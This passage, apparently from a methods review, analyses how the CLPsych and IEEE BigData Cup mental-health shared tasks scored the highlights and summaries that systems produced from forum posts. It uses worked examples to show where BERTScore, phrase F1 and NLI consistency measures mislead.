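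The extracted phrases are meant to keep the summary close to the text. In one case without them, the model misread a user's post about a past suicide attempt and a wish to do it now as a wish for success, and reported that the user distrusted their own achievements. Jeon and colleagues found that such errors were frequent without the extracts, but give no count. Extraction can also introduce errors into the summary, because the first prompt sometimes returned compliments to the forum as evidence of risk, and the second prompt tells the model to include the information from the extracts.

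Under the grading prompt, a summary earns a 10 only if every statement in it follows from the posts. But the prompt also describes consistency in terms of how much information the summary includes, which seems to be a different quality. "The writer sleeps badly" follows from the invented post and would deserve a 10 by the first standard, although it leaves out nearly everything. Even a perfect grader could only choose among the candidates, so if they all claimed that the writer lives alone, the chosen summary would too.

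With SOLAR as the only summarizer, consistency was .973. When MentaLLaMA also supplied candidates, the grader chose SOLAR's summary for 93 users and MentaLLaMA's for 32, and consistency was .970. Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that general models summarize better than specialized ones. But the consistency scores differ by only .003, and SOLAR graded its own summaries, which raises a question about the reliability of language-model judges. Jeon and colleagues also report no score for a single ungraded summary, so the benefit of grading is unknown.

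In *CUNY at CLPsych 2026*, Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (2026) had three language models each write a summary for that year's task, then used a fourth step to pick the best. Measured by average consistency, this step did no better than picking at random. With one, two and three worked examples in the prompt, the chosen summaries scored .760, .766 and .777, while a random pick would have scored about .762, .772 and .772. Always using the best of the three models, gpt-oss-120b, gave .779, .797 and .806.

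A model can also revise one summary repeatedly. In Tran and Matsui's system for the 2024 task, as Chim and colleagues describe it, the model first generated highlights, summaries and risk assessments. The team added the outputs that best fitted the user's risk level to the prompt as background knowledge. The model then revised its new summary and highlights until they stopped changing. The system scored .961 for consistency, ranking eighth of 14 teams.

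A summary may still be wrong when it has stopped changing. If the model doesn't flag "lives alone" in the first round, it may well not flag it in the fifth. Selecting background knowledge that fits the risk level also makes the summary more likely to support that level than to cast doubt on it. The overall score can't separate the effect of revision from the effects of the model and the added knowledge.

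### Summaries of change over time

For the 2025 task on self-states, the CLPsych organisers asked for a summary of each post and a summary of each user's timeline, a series of posts in date order. Tseriotou and colleagues wanted the summaries to describe which self-state dominated, how emotions, behaviour, thoughts and desires affected one another, and how the balance shifted. If the invented writer's second post came at the end of a timeline, a good summary would describe the sister's support first and then the threat to it.

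Tseriotou and colleagues also found that the systems' summaries were more consistent with the expert's when annotators had marked more maladaptive passages in a post. The number of adaptive passages made almost no difference. They infer that models synthesize negative content more easily than positive content, possibly because positive signs are subtler.

The 2026 task, described by Ali and colleagues, narrowed the subject to changes in well-being or mood. Each summary covers a sequence of posts around a "switch", a sudden change in well-being between two posts, or an "escalation", a gradual intensification of mood. The summary must describe how the change came about and its direction.

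Ziaei Bideh and colleagues, at the City University of New York (CUNY), built a pipeline for writing the summary. Three language models first label the emotions, behaviour, thoughts and desires in each post, and a majority vote over seven predictions determines the final labels. Two conventional classifiers then use features from those labels to detect switches and escalations. Finally, a language model receives the posts with all the predicted labels and writes the summary. Its prompt also contains training sequences with the experts' labels and summaries as worked examples.

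The team compared several versions. In the table, ROUGE-L recall is the share of words in the expert summary that also appear, in the same order, in the system's summary.

| Version | Consistency | Contradiction | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline, no examples | .763 | .753 | .255 |
| Worked examples without labels | .797 | .696 | .283 |
| Summary of single-post summaries | .722 | .808 | .244 |
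| Labels in the worked examples only | .789 | .714 | .292 |
| Labels in the examples and predicted labels for the new posts | .818 | .621 | .305 |

The full pipeline scored best on all three measures, though the team ran it after the official competition. Adding labels only to the examples did not improve consistency, perhaps because the new posts then looked different from the examples. Adding labels to the new posts helped, even though many were wrong. The labelling step's F1 was only .442, though this was the highest of any team.

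The gain from .797 to .818 is still weak evidence, because the test set had only ten users and, on the team's validation data, going from one worked example to three changed consistency by more than that. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Team MKC at CLPsych 2026*, also supplied predicted labels, but their consistency scores were well below the baseline, at .669 and .654. They had trained two models with about four billion parameters to write summaries from posts with the experts' labels, then ran them with predicted ones. They suspect that errors in the labels carried through to the summaries and that there was too little training data. Training on only correct labels may also have contributed, because it doesn't teach a model to discount wrong ones. The CUNY team used better labels and larger models without further training, so the two results don't settle whether predicted labels help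 in general.

The CUNY team's worst version summarized each post and then summarized the summaries. Ziaei Bideh and colleagues think this discards details needed to describe how posts relate to each other. With the invented posts, the first summary might be "poor sleep, feels unnoticed, has some support" and the second "a relative is moving away". The final step would then be missing the fact that the relative is the support. But on the training data, the same method raised the consistency of two much smaller models, from .709 to .738 and from .715 to .725. This may be because shorter input helps small models more than the lost detail hurts them.

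A far simpler system had the highest consistency of these 2026 systems. Buyanov, Valieva and Mazurina (2026), in *psytechlab at CLPsych 2026*, gave the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 a prompt of a few lines that asked for a summary starting with the dominant self-state. Its consistency was .857, against .801 for the task's winning team, and its contradiction score was also better. But its ROUGE-L recall was .078, while the winner's was .266. ROUGE-L compares wording, which is a crude measure of content, but BERTScore recall, which compares meaning, was also less than half the winner's. The summaries evidently contained little of what the experts had written. For example, if a summary of the invented posts read "The writer is going through a difficult time", it would not contradict an expert's account, but a clinician would learn almost nothing from it.

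## Scoring highlights against expert spans

The highlight scores in the tables above, such as a recall of .910 or a phrase F1 of .787, all come from comparing a system's highlights with passages that annotators marked. Different ways of making this comparison often rank systems differently. The simplest count the words that the system's highlights share with the annotators' passages. The CLPsych tasks use BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts and can give a high score even when they share no words.

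### Counting shared text

Because systems copy their highlights from the post, a program can work out exactly which words each highlight covers. Suppose the annotators marked two passages in the invented post, "not slept properly for weeks" and "Nobody would notice if I were gone". Four measures are common:

- Exact match counts a predicted highlight only if it begins and ends at the same words as a reference highlight.
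- Intersection over union (IoU) divides the words that two highlights share by the words that appear in either. The pair counts as a match if the result is above a threshold, here one half.
- Word F1 ignores where highlights begin and end. It compares all the words the system highlighted with all the words the annotators marked.
- Coverage is the share of reference highlights that the system's highlights cover to a given extent, here at least 80% of their characters.

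The table applies them to five possible outputs.

| Predicted highlights | Exact-match F1 | IoU F1 | Word F1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reference passages, word for word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "have not slept properly for weeks" and "would notice if I were gone" | 0 | 1 | .92 | .50 |
| Both reference passages joined into one highlight | 0 | .67 | 1 | 1 |
| The whole post | 0 | 0 | .71 | 1 |
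| "weeks" and "gone" | 0 | 0 | .29 | 0 |

In the second row, one highlight begins a word too early and the other a word too late, so exact match falls to zero. Coverage falls to a half because the second highlight leaves out "Nobody" and the space after it, which are 7 of the passage's 34 characters. The 79% that remains is below the threshold. If coverage were counted in words, the same highlight would cover six sevenths of the passage and pass.

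Word F1 is still .92 when the highlight leaves out "Nobody", even though the highlight then reads as if people would notice. None of the four measures depends on what the words mean. The relaxed F1 that the CLPsych organisers used for agreement between annotators is even more lenient and would be 1 in every row.

In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) argue for word-level scores with an example like the third row. Two reference passages of 45 characters each are separated by 10 characters, and a system highlights all 100. The exact-match score is zero, while word-level precision is .9 and recall is 1. They prefer the word-level score because it does not depend on whether an annotator likes a few long highlights or many short ones.

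The choice of measure matters in their own results, where each of three systems was best on a different measure. They tested systems that answer a search query by copying passages from research papers, using 100 pairs of a query and an excerpt. A small model they trained for the task had the best word F1, at 53.6%. But only 27% of its highlights lay entirely within the reference passages, compared with 53% for GLM-5, a general language model. Mistral Small, with a prompt that encouraged longer passages, covered at least 80% of the text in 65% of the reference passages, compared with 37% for the small model.

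### How BERTScore compares two texts

Counting shared words is a poor way to compare texts that can express the same thing differently. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". Older measures rate "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars" because it shares more words with the reference.

BERTScore first runs both texts through a language model, the encoder, which gives every token an embedding that depends on the words around it. It then calculates the cosine similarity between each token in one text and each token in the other. The similarity is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each token keeps only its best match:

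R_BERT = (1/|x|) × Σ over reference tokens i of [ max over predicted tokens j of cos(i, j) ]

P_BERT = (1/|p|) × Σ over predicted tokens j of [ max over reference tokens i of cos(i, j) ]

Here |x| is the number of tokens in the reference and |p| is the number in the prediction. R_BERT is low if part of the reference has no good match in the prediction, and P_BERT is low if the prediction contains material unlike anything in the reference.

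In an example with invented similarity scores, the reference is "Nobody would notice if I were gone" and the prediction is "would notice if I were gone". The six shared words match at .95, and the best match for "Nobody" is only .75. R_BERT is then (6 × .95 + .75) / 7, or .92, and P_BERT is .95. Like word F1, BERTScore falls only slightly when the prediction omits the negation. Zhang and colleagues offer a version that gives rare tokens more weight, but "nobody" is unlikely to be rare in a forum where many people write about loneliness.

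For highlights, BERTScore's main advantage is that it can credit a good alternative. If the writer had repeated the same belief in another sentence, and the annotators had marked one sentence and the system the other, every overlap measure would give zero, but BERTScore would give considerable credit. Its disadvantage is that it ignores where a highlight comes from, so a sentence on the same topic also earns credit when it isn't evidence for the label.

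Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems and found it agreed with human judgements better than earlier measures did. In those tasks, the output should mean the same as the reference. Finding the right passages in a post is a different task, so these tests offer only indirect support for using BERTScore to rank highlights.

### The 2024 formulas

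Chim and colleagues built the measures for the 2024 task on these two scores. For a user with a set E of reference highlights and a set H of predicted ones, they are:

recall = (1/|E|) × Σ over e in E of [ max over h in H of R_BERT(e, h) ]

precision = (1/|H|) × Σ over h in H of [ max over e in E of P_BERT(h, e) ]

Recall was the main measure and determined the teams' ranking. An extra highlight can never lower recall, because only the best match for each reference highlight counts. Precision can fall when a system adds a poor highlight, but it is averaged over highlights, not words, so a single irrelevant word has the same weight as an irrelevant paragraph.

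Weighted recall adds a penalty for length. The program counts the tokens in all of a user's reference highlights (n_ref) and in all the predicted ones (n_pred), and multiplies recall by

w = n_ref / n_pred if n_pred is larger than n_ref, and w = 1 otherwise

If the reference highlights contain 20 tokens and the predicted ones 100, w is 0.2, and a recall of .90 becomes .18. In the running example, the annotators marked 12 words, so highlighting all 22 words of the post would multiply recall by 12/22, or .55. The weight does not penalize a system for highlighting too little, though its recall will usually be lower. The weight also doesn't depend on which words the system chose, so twelve badly chosen words get the same weight as the twelve the annotators marked.

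### Length and duplicates in the 2024 results

Two teams tied in 2024 with a recall of .910, the main measure, but their weighted recall differed widely. Uluslu and colleagues' two-step prompt scored .742, while MHNLP, which submitted no paper, scored .197. Dividing each figure by .910 gives an average weight of about .82 for Uluslu and colleagues and .22 for MHNLP, so MHNLP must have highlighted several times as much text as the annotators did for a typical user.

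The two measures produce very different rankings across the 15 teams:

| Team | Recall (rank) | Weighted recall (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Tanaka and Fukazawa | .944 (1) | .489 (13) |
| Singh and colleagues | .943 (2) | .527 (11) |
| Sandu and colleagues | .939 (3) | .390 (14) |
| Uluslu and colleagues | .910 (8) | .742 (2) |
| MHNLP | .910 (8) | .197 (15) |
| Koushik and colleagues | .886 (12) | .784 (1) |

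None of the top five teams by recall is among the top five by weighted recall. This comparison is slightly unfair to teams that submitted several versions, because Chim and colleagues list only each team's version with the best recall. Still, the highest weighted recall in the official table, .784, is below the .790 that Varadarajan and colleagues later obtained by highlighting a random quarter of the sentences. These results are from 2024 and the models are long out of date, but a newer model could also gain recall by highlighting more text.

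Sandu and colleagues showed the effect with their own system. The eight runs of their language model often produced longer and shorter versions of the same passage, and they kept only the longest in their official submission. When they left the overlapping duplicates in, recall rose from .935 to .941 and precision from .905 to .907, while weighted recall fell from .553 to .398. The duplicates contain no new evidence and would make a clinician read the same words more than once, but each one is another chance to match the exact length and wording of a reference highlight.

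Sandu and colleagues also noticed that systems with short highlights had lower recall than systems that returned whole sentences. Their own recall was .921 with windows around high-scoring phrases and .939 with a submission that combined full sentences with summaries from a language model. They could not tell whether the difference came from BERTScore or from how the annotators had marked the posts. Both explanations are plausible, because a longer highlight has more tokens that could be the best match for a reference token, and if the annotators mostly marked full sentences, a full sentence is also the right answer.

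### Users with no highlights

In five of the 15 rows of the 2024 results table, the printed harmonic mean of precision and recall does not match the printed precision and recall. For a team called LAMA, a recall of .577 and a precision of .899 give a harmonic mean of .703, but the table shows .888. For MHNLP, the table shows .909 instead of .899. For three other teams, the printed mean is higher than both precision and recall, which is impossible for a harmonic mean. The other ten rows match to within rounding.

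A likely cause, though this is an inference, is that the columns are averages over different sets of users. If a system returns no highlights for a user, its recall is zero but its precision is undefined. The recall column may count such users as zeros while the other two columns leave them out. If so, LAMA's system returned nothing for about a third of the users and had a recall of roughly .88 on the rest, while the other four teams' systems returned nothing for between 2% and 6% of users.

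If this is right, LAMA's recall is low mainly because output is missing, and it reveals little about the quality of the highlights LAMA did return. The 90% precision would also mislead clinicians, because it would not reflect a serious fault: the system gave them no evidence for one in three people.

### The floor under the scores

Raw BERTScore gives high values even to unrelated texts, so a recall of .910 does not necessarily mean a near-perfect match. Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues observed a much narrower range in practice, possibly because of how the embeddings are arranged.

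Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, measured this floor using 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit. They had five language models answer the questions and compared each answer with people's replies, keeping the best match for each question. They then repeated the comparison with each answer replaced by an answer to a different question. These random pairings had an average BERTScore F1 of 84.25%, while the real answers scored between 85.3% and 86.6%, depending on the model. A researcher who saw only a score of 86% might conclude that the model agreed closely with people, although an answer to a different question would have scored almost as well.

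Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling the scores to make them easier to read. They average BERTScore over a million random pairs of sentences to get a baseline b, and then calculate

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

Rescaling turns a score equal to b into 0 and leaves a score of 1 unchanged. The figures in *RECOM* imply that b is about .817, so a raw score of .866 becomes .049 / .183, or about .27. The five models had rescaled scores between 19.8% and 26.6%.

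The random pairs still scored 13.8% after rescaling rather than zero, probably for two reasons. The baseline comes from sentences on all kinds of subjects, while these texts all came from one forum and had a similar style. Krishnappa and colleagues also kept only the best match among many replies (the median was 14), and the best of many poor matches can score fairly well. Both conditions hold in the CLPsych task, where all the posts come from mental health forums and each reference highlight is scored by its best match. Unrelated highlights would therefore probably score well above b.

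Highlighting a random quarter of the sentences gave a recall of .887 in 2024, which can serve as a rough baseline. If we set that to 0 and perfect recall to 1, the winning recall of .944 becomes .057 / .113, or about .50, and the .910 of Uluslu and colleagues becomes about .20. The rescaled scores are lower and further apart. The baseline is strict because random sentences from a suicide forum often contain real evidence, but it is too lenient on any system that highlighted more than a quarter of the text.

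Length also affects comparisons between systems. In *RECOM*, ranking the five models by BERTScore precision gave almost the same order as ranking them from shortest answers to longest. Qwen2.5 came first with answers averaging 12 words, and the two models with answers of about 32 words came last. The largest difference between two models fell from 0.63 standard deviations to 0.09 after Krishnappa and colleagues removed the part of each score that answer length could predict. *RECOM* scored answers to open questions rather than highlights, but the same mechanism should apply. A short highlight has fewer tokens that might lack a match, which helps precision, and a long one has more tokens that could match the expert span, which helps recall.

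Rescaling does not change the order of systems by recall, since it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same number. It can change the order by weighted recall, however. Suppose system X has a raw recall of .94 and highlights twice as much text as the annotators, so its weight is .50. System Y has a recall of only .86 and a weight of .56. With a baseline of .80, the results are:

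| System | Raw recall | Weight | Raw weighted recall | Rescaled recall | Rescaled weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | .94 | .50 | .47 | .70 | .35 |
| Y | .86 | .56 | .48 | .30 | .17 |

Y is slightly ahead on the raw scores and far behind on the rescaled ones. Raw recall varies so little between systems that weighted recall depends mostly on the weight. The weighted recall scores from 2024, which appear to be based on raw scores, therefore mostly measure how much text a system highlighted. They help identify systems that highlight too much, but a high score is weak evidence that a system found the right passages.

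### The 2025 results

In the 2025 task on self-states, Tseriotou and colleagues kept the recall formula and applied the recommended rescaling. Scores were much lower than in 2024 and covered a much wider range.

| System | Recall | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|
| uOttawa (Llama 3.3 70B, one worked example) | .64 | .50 |
| MMKA (a smaller model trained on the marked spans) | .60 | .34 |
| Baseline: Llama 3.1 8B, untrained for the task, five posts at a time | .50 | .26 |
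| Baseline: the same model, one post at a time | .36 | .34 |
| NoviceTrio | −.03 | −.03 |
| One annotator scored against the other, 23 posts | .469 | .387 |

The 2024 and 2025 scores are not comparable, so the drop from .944 to .64 does not mean that systems got worse. The 2025 scores are rescaled, the annotators marked a different kind of evidence in different posts, and Tseriotou and colleagues used the encoder deberta-xlarge-mnli, while the 2024 formulas come with no named encoder.

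A negative score means the best matches were, on average, less similar to the reference highlights than random sentences are to each other. Without rescaling, a system with a negative score might well have had a recall of .7 or .8 and looked merely mediocre.

The two baselines show the effect of length again. When the model received a post together with the person's four previous ones, recall rose by .14 and weighted recall fell by .08. MMKA came second on recall but ranked in the lower half on weighted recall. The uOttawa result is more convincing because the system ranked first among the 14 teams' entries on both measures.

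The last row of the table shows how the two annotators scored against each other under the same formulas. Tseriotou and colleagues describe this result as an upper bound for systems, but seven teams and the five-post baseline clearly exceeded the annotators' recall of .469. A system that highlights every sentence expressing a belief will match both annotators, even where they chose different sentences. Recall rewards highlighting more text, so a person who marks one passage for each element is at a disadvantage.

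Excess text cannot be the whole explanation, because six teams also exceeded the annotators' weighted recall. The two comparisons cover different numbers of posts, and the 23 double-annotated posts may have been harder. Systems could also learn the annotators' habits from the training data. The .469 score reflects how much two trained people differed under this rule, and a system can exceed it without producing better highlights than a person.

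### Whether extra highlights should cost anything

Tseriotou and colleagues give two reasons for ranking systems by recall. First, missing important evidence does more harm than supplying too much. Second, under the rule of one salient span per element, precision could penalize a system for valid evidence.

Sandu and colleagues reply that surplus highlights can slow an expert looking for signs of risk, and that relying on a single measure can be harmful. They would prefer experts to judge the systems on several criteria.

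Both sides are right about the harm they describe. The organisers' second reason is a good argument against precision, which depends on whether a highlight resembles something the annotators marked. But it doesn't justify ignoring length, because anyone can count the words a clinician has to read without deciding which of them are evidence. The first reason also has a limit, since highlighting the whole post would overlook nothing but leave the clinician to read all of it.

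Weighted recall is meant to account for reading time, but it treats the amount of text the annotators marked as the right amount and halves the value of the output with every doubling beyond it. That is much too harsh for a 22-word post, which takes only a few seconds to read in full. A fairer comparison would fix the amount of text in advance, for example at a quarter of each post, and rank systems by their recall within it. Varadarajan and colleagues' comparison of archetypes with random sentences came close to this, because both methods selected about the same share of sentences. The archetypes' lead in recall was small, but it is much less likely to be the result of selecting more text.

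### Phrase F1 in the 2026 Cup

The IEEE BigData Cup again scored highlights by the text they shared with the reference. In their proposal, the organisers, Li and colleagues, announced a "token-level partial match F1", which suggests partial credit for each shared word. The teams' papers describe a different measure called phrase F1, most fully in *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (Li, Li and Gao, 2026). A predicted phrase matches a reference phrase if one contains the other, ignoring capitalisation, and the longer has at most three times as many tokens as the shorter. Each phrase can match only once. Precision is the share of predicted phrases that match, and recall is the share of reference phrases that match.

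The table applies the rule to two reference phrases from the invented post, "not slept properly for weeks" and "Nobody would notice if I were gone". Each word counts as one token.

| Predicted phrase | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "if I were gone" | Match | Part of a reference phrase, which is 1.75 times as long |
| "were gone" | No match | The reference phrase is 3.5 times as long |
| "would notice if I were gone" | Match | Part of a reference phrase, despite the missing "Nobody" |
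| "I have not slept properly" | No match | Neither phrase contains the other |
| Both reference phrases joined | One match | It contains both, but can match only one |
| The whole post | No match | More than three times as long as either phrase |

Under this rule, a highlight that is too long or too short can still earn credit, within limits, but one that is shifted relative to the reference phrase earns none. For example, "I have not slept properly" shares three words with the reference phrase and conveys almost the same information, but it scores zero, as it would under exact match, because it starts and ends too early.

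Phrase F1 penalizes duplicates, because a second copy of a phrase cannot match anything and so lowers precision. Li, Li and Gao designed their system with this penalty in mind. It scores candidate phrases, removes overlapping ones and returns at most two or three, depending on the predicted risk level. In tests on the training data, their final method for choosing among the candidates reduced the average number of phrases per post from 1.35 to 1.01 and raised phrase F1 from .749 to .761. Precision rose from .724 to .772, but recall fell. Under the CLPsych formula, deleting highlights could not have raised the main score.

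The containment rule also depends on reference phrases that appear word for word in the post, because a system that copies text exactly may still fail to match a paraphrase. The organisers' proposal allowed "closely paraphrased" expressions, and Hu and colleagues revised 28 annotations that were paraphrases or did not match the source text. They also removed an annotation that covered an entire post, which a short phrase could not match because of the length limit.

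Evidence scores from different teams are hard to compare. The public leaderboard combined the scores for risk level and evidence, so each team's evidence score comes from its own tests. Hu and colleagues scored .7605 on a row-based macro F1, which they used to choose their model and list separately from the official phrase F1. Li, Li and Gao report almost the same number, .761, but on a different measure.

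### Posts without evidence

About a third of the Cup's posts have no evidence phrase, so F1 is undefined for them. Recall is zero divided by zero when the reference is empty, and so is precision if the system also returns nothing. Neither the organisers' proposal nor the three teams' descriptions of the measure give a rule for scoring these posts.

However, the published scores imply that Feng and colleagues give credit when a system correctly predicts no evidence phrase. They define phrase F1 as the average score per post over all 1,635 training posts, of which 588 have no evidence phrase. If those 588 always scored zero, even a perfect system could average only 1,047 / 1,635, or .64. Yet every system they tested scored above .70, and the best reached .787. The usual convention would be to give a correct empty answer a full score of 1, and a phrase predicted for such a post would presumably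 score 0.

If so, a program that never highlights anything would have a phrase F1 of .36. The best system's .787 also includes a good deal of credit for highlighting nothing. Its average on posts with evidence would be only .67 if it handled every post without evidence correctly, and higher if it made mistakes on those posts.

The convention also affects when a system should stay silent. Let p be the probability that a post has no marked evidence, and f the score the system would expect if it does. Returning nothing earns p on average, while returning its best phrases earns (1 − p) × f. Silence is the better choice whenever

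p > f / (1 + f)

With f at .7, the threshold is about .41. To maximise its score, a system should therefore return nothing for a post to which it assigns a 55% probability of containing evidence. This contradicts the CLPsych organisers' view that missing evidence is the worse mistake.

It also explains why it is attractive to delete all phrases after an "indicator" prediction, since indicator posts rarely have marked evidence. Li, Li and Gao use such a rule too. If the invented post were an indicator post with no marked evidence, a system that highlighted "Nobody would notice if I were gone" would score 0 for it, and a system that returned nothing would score 1. In the 2024 CLPsych task, the same highlight could have earned close to full marks, and an empty answer would have had a recall of zero.

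## Scoring summaries with inference models

Measures that compare wording treat "The writer mentions a plan" and "The writer mentions no plan" as nearly the same, because the sentences differ by only one word. Since 2024, the CLPsych organisers have scored summaries mainly with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

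### What an NLI model returns

An NLI model processes two pieces of text together, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral that add up to one. Entailment means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, contradiction means that it must be false, and neutral means that it could be either. The table gives invented probabilities for the premise "The writer's sister calls every week".

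| Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer is in touch with a relative | .97 | .02 | .01 |
| The writer lives alone | .02 | .95 | .03 |
| The writer has no contact with their family | .01 | .02 | .97 |

The order of the two sentences matters for entailment. The sister's weekly calls imply being in touch with a relative, but the reverse isn't true.

Chim and colleagues used a version of the language model DeBERTa, and Tseriotou and colleagues used the same version a year later. It was trained on five general collections of sentence pairs, listed in its name, none of which consists of mental health posts. This is probably a minor problem for the two main scores, which compare one summary with another, since both are usually in plain third-person prose. It is more serious when the premise comes directly from a forum post.

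### Consistency and contradiction

Let S be the sentences of the submitted summary, G the sentences of the expert's summary, and C(g, s) the probability of contradiction with g as the premise and s as the hypothesis. Chim and colleagues define two scores:

consistency = 1 − (1 / (|S| × |G|)) × Σ over s in S, g in G of C(g, s)

contradiction = (1/|S|) × Σ over s in S of [ max over g in G of C(g, s) ]

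Consistency is one minus the average contradiction value over all pairs of sentences. The contradiction score is the average of the highest contradiction value for each submitted sentence, so lower is better.

Suppose the expert summarized the invented post in three sentences: "The writer has slept badly for weeks. They believe that nobody would notice if they were gone. Their sister's weekly calls help." A system gets the first two points right but ends with "They have no contact with their family". The NLI model might return these contradiction probabilities, again invented:

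| Submitted sentence | Expert: poor sleep | Expert: nobody would notice | Expert: sister's calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor sleep | .02 | .02 | .02 |
| Nobody would notice | .02 | .02 | .02 |
| No contact with family | .02 | .02 | .95 |

The nine values add up to 1.11, so consistency is 1 − 1.11/9, or .877. The worst values in the three rows are .02, .02 and .95, which average .33.

If both summaries had six sentences and still only one conflicting pair, consistency would be .954 and contradiction .175. The error would mislead the clinician about the sister just as badly, but it would affect the scores less. When each summary has n sentences, one such error lowers consistency by .93/n² and raises contradiction by .93/n, so doubling the length cuts the effect on consistency to a quarter and the effect on contradiction to half.

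A system can also dilute an error by adding harmless sentences to its summary, even if the expert writes nothing more. Adding three to the faulty summary above raises consistency from .877 to .928 and lowers contradiction from .33 to .175. The added sentences don't have to be true, as long as they don't conflict with anything the expert wrote.

### Bad summaries with good scores

Chim and colleagues treat consistency as the absence of contradiction, a much weaker property than being right or useful. The next table shows the scores of four poor summaries against the same expert summary, using .02 for every pair that doesn't conflict.

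| Submitted summary | Problem | Consistency | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The writer describes some personal difficulties." | Too vague to be useful | .98 | .02 |
| "The writer reports weeks of poor sleep." | Omits the belief and the sister | .98 | .02 |
| The expert's three sentences and "The writer lives alone." | Invented claim | .98 | .02 |
| The summary with "They have no contact with their family." | False claim | .877 | .33 |

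Only the last one loses points. Omissions aren't penalized because both formulas average over pairs that include a submitted sentence, and a missing sentence forms no pairs. The invented claim isn't penalized because the expert didn't write about where the person lives.

A summary can also score worse for being accurate. An NLI model might well classify "nobody would notice if they were gone" and "their sister's weekly calls help" as contradictory, although both accurately describe the post. If it gave that pair a contradiction probability of .60 in either order, a system that reproduced the expert's summary word for word would have a consistency of only .851 and a contradiction score of .41. Leaving out the sister would improve these to .883 and .31, and reporting only the poor sleep would bring them back to .98 and .02.

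Chim and colleagues expected most summaries to contain some natural contradiction, since the evidence can include both risk factors and protective factors. This suggests another reason, besides subtler signs, why consistency was lower for users at lower risk. If summaries for these users mix reassuring and worrying evidence more often, they would score lower even when they are equally good.

The same doubt applies to Tseriotou and colleagues' inference that models synthesize negative content more easily than positive content. In their 2025 results, summaries were also less consistent with the expert's for posts by people who were functioning well. The measure could explain this difference, because an NLI model has fewer chances to wrongly score a mixed picture as a conflict when a post is almost entirely negative. Any inconsistency found by scoring the expert summaries against themselves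 must come from the measure, so that test would help to separate the two explanations.

### The 2024 results

Fourteen teams submitted summaries in 2024, with consistency scores from .873 to .979. Nine teams scored above .95, and the first and sixth were only .006 apart. If every summary and reference had three sentences, that gap would equal one more clear contradiction for each of about seven of the 125 users. If each had six sentences, it would equal one more for each of about 29 users. This gap is therefore hard to convert into a number of mistakes without knowing the length of the teams' summaries.

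It is also unclear how much room for improvement a score of .979 leaves. The organisers could get a high baseline by scoring one expert's summary against another's for the same user, and a low one by scoring each summary against the reference for a different person. Even the mismatched summaries might score highly, because sentences about unrelated matters are mostly neutral towards each other.

The two measures mostly rank the teams in the same order. One exception is LAMA, which had the best contradiction score, .060, but came only seventh on consistency, with .964. Missing summaries could explain this. If the program scored them as zero on both measures, each missing summary would lower LAMA's consistency but improve its contradiction score. Two missing summaries out of 125 would produce roughly this pattern, but so would many mild conflicts spread evenly over the reference sentences.

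### The entailment score of 2025

In 2025, Tseriotou and colleagues kept both scores and added a third for the summaries of single posts. It tests whether the passages a system extracted support the summary it wrote. With H as the system's own highlights and E(h, s) as the probability that highlight h entails summary sentence s, the formula is

entailment = (1/|H|) × Σ over h in H of [ max over s in S of E(h, s) ]

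The score is an average over highlights, not summary sentences. If three highlights each entail one sentence of the summary, the score is close to 1, and it stays close to 1 if the system adds "The writer lives alone" or ten other invented sentences. The formula doesn't use the expert's highlights or summary.

Scoring each summary sentence against one highlight at a time penalizes summaries that combine evidence. For example, a summary might say "The writer describes weeks of poor sleep and a belief that nobody would miss them". The highlight "not slept properly for weeks" supports only the first half of that sentence, and "Nobody would notice if I were gone" supports only the second, so neither entails the whole sentence. A system that restated each highlight in a separate sentence would score higher, even though the reason for writing a summary is to combine evidence.

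The table shows selected results. The baselines use Llama 3.1 8B with instructions but no examples. The second baseline writes a short ordinary summary, then turns it into a summary of self-states.

| System | Consistency, single posts | Contradiction, single posts | Entailment, single posts | Consistency, timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLUE | .91 | .53 | .59 | .95 |
| EAIonFlux | .89 | .78 | .76 | .91 |
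| Baseline, two steps | .89 | .84 | – | .94 |
| Baseline, one step | .88 | .85 | – | .88 |
| BULUSI | .87 | .81 | .81 | .94 |
| PsyMetric | .70 | .56 | .47 | .93 |
| CIOL | .61 | .97 | .81 | .61 |

Only one of the 11 teams with post summaries beat the two-step baseline on consistency, by .02. On timeline summaries, the best team beat the baseline by .01. Either the teams' extra work improved the summaries very little or the measure could not detect the improvement.

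BULUSI's high consistency (.87) and high contradiction score (.81) can both come from the same conflicts. If a submitted sentence contradicts one of six expert sentences at .81 and the others hardly at all, its average contradiction is about .135, which corresponds to a consistency of about .87. Much of this conflict may be harmless, because the summaries had to cover both adaptive and maladaptive states, and a sentence about one can easily seem to contradict a sentence about the other.

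CIOL tied with BULUSI for the highest entailment score but had the lowest consistency. Entailment compares a summary with the system's own highlights, while consistency compares it with the expert's summary, so a summary that follows from badly chosen highlights can score well on the first and poorly on the second. CIOL's highlights had a recall of only .25, against .64 for the best team, so they probably missed much of what the annotators considered important.

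Suppose a system highlights only "My sister calls every Sunday and that helps" in the invented post, then writes, "The writer finds their sister's calls helpful. They feel valued by the people around them and are coping well." The highlight entails the first sentence, so the entailment score is nearly perfect. The second sentence is unsupported and conflicts with the expert's account, which lowers the consistency score but not the entailment score. CIOL's contradiction score of .97 means that almost every sentence it submitted contradicted at least one of the expert's.

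Tseriotou and colleagues intended the entailment score for later analysis and did not rank teams by it. They point out that the score is informative only if a system used its highlights to write the summary. Otherwise, a high score shows that two separate outputs happen to agree.

### Four measures in 2026

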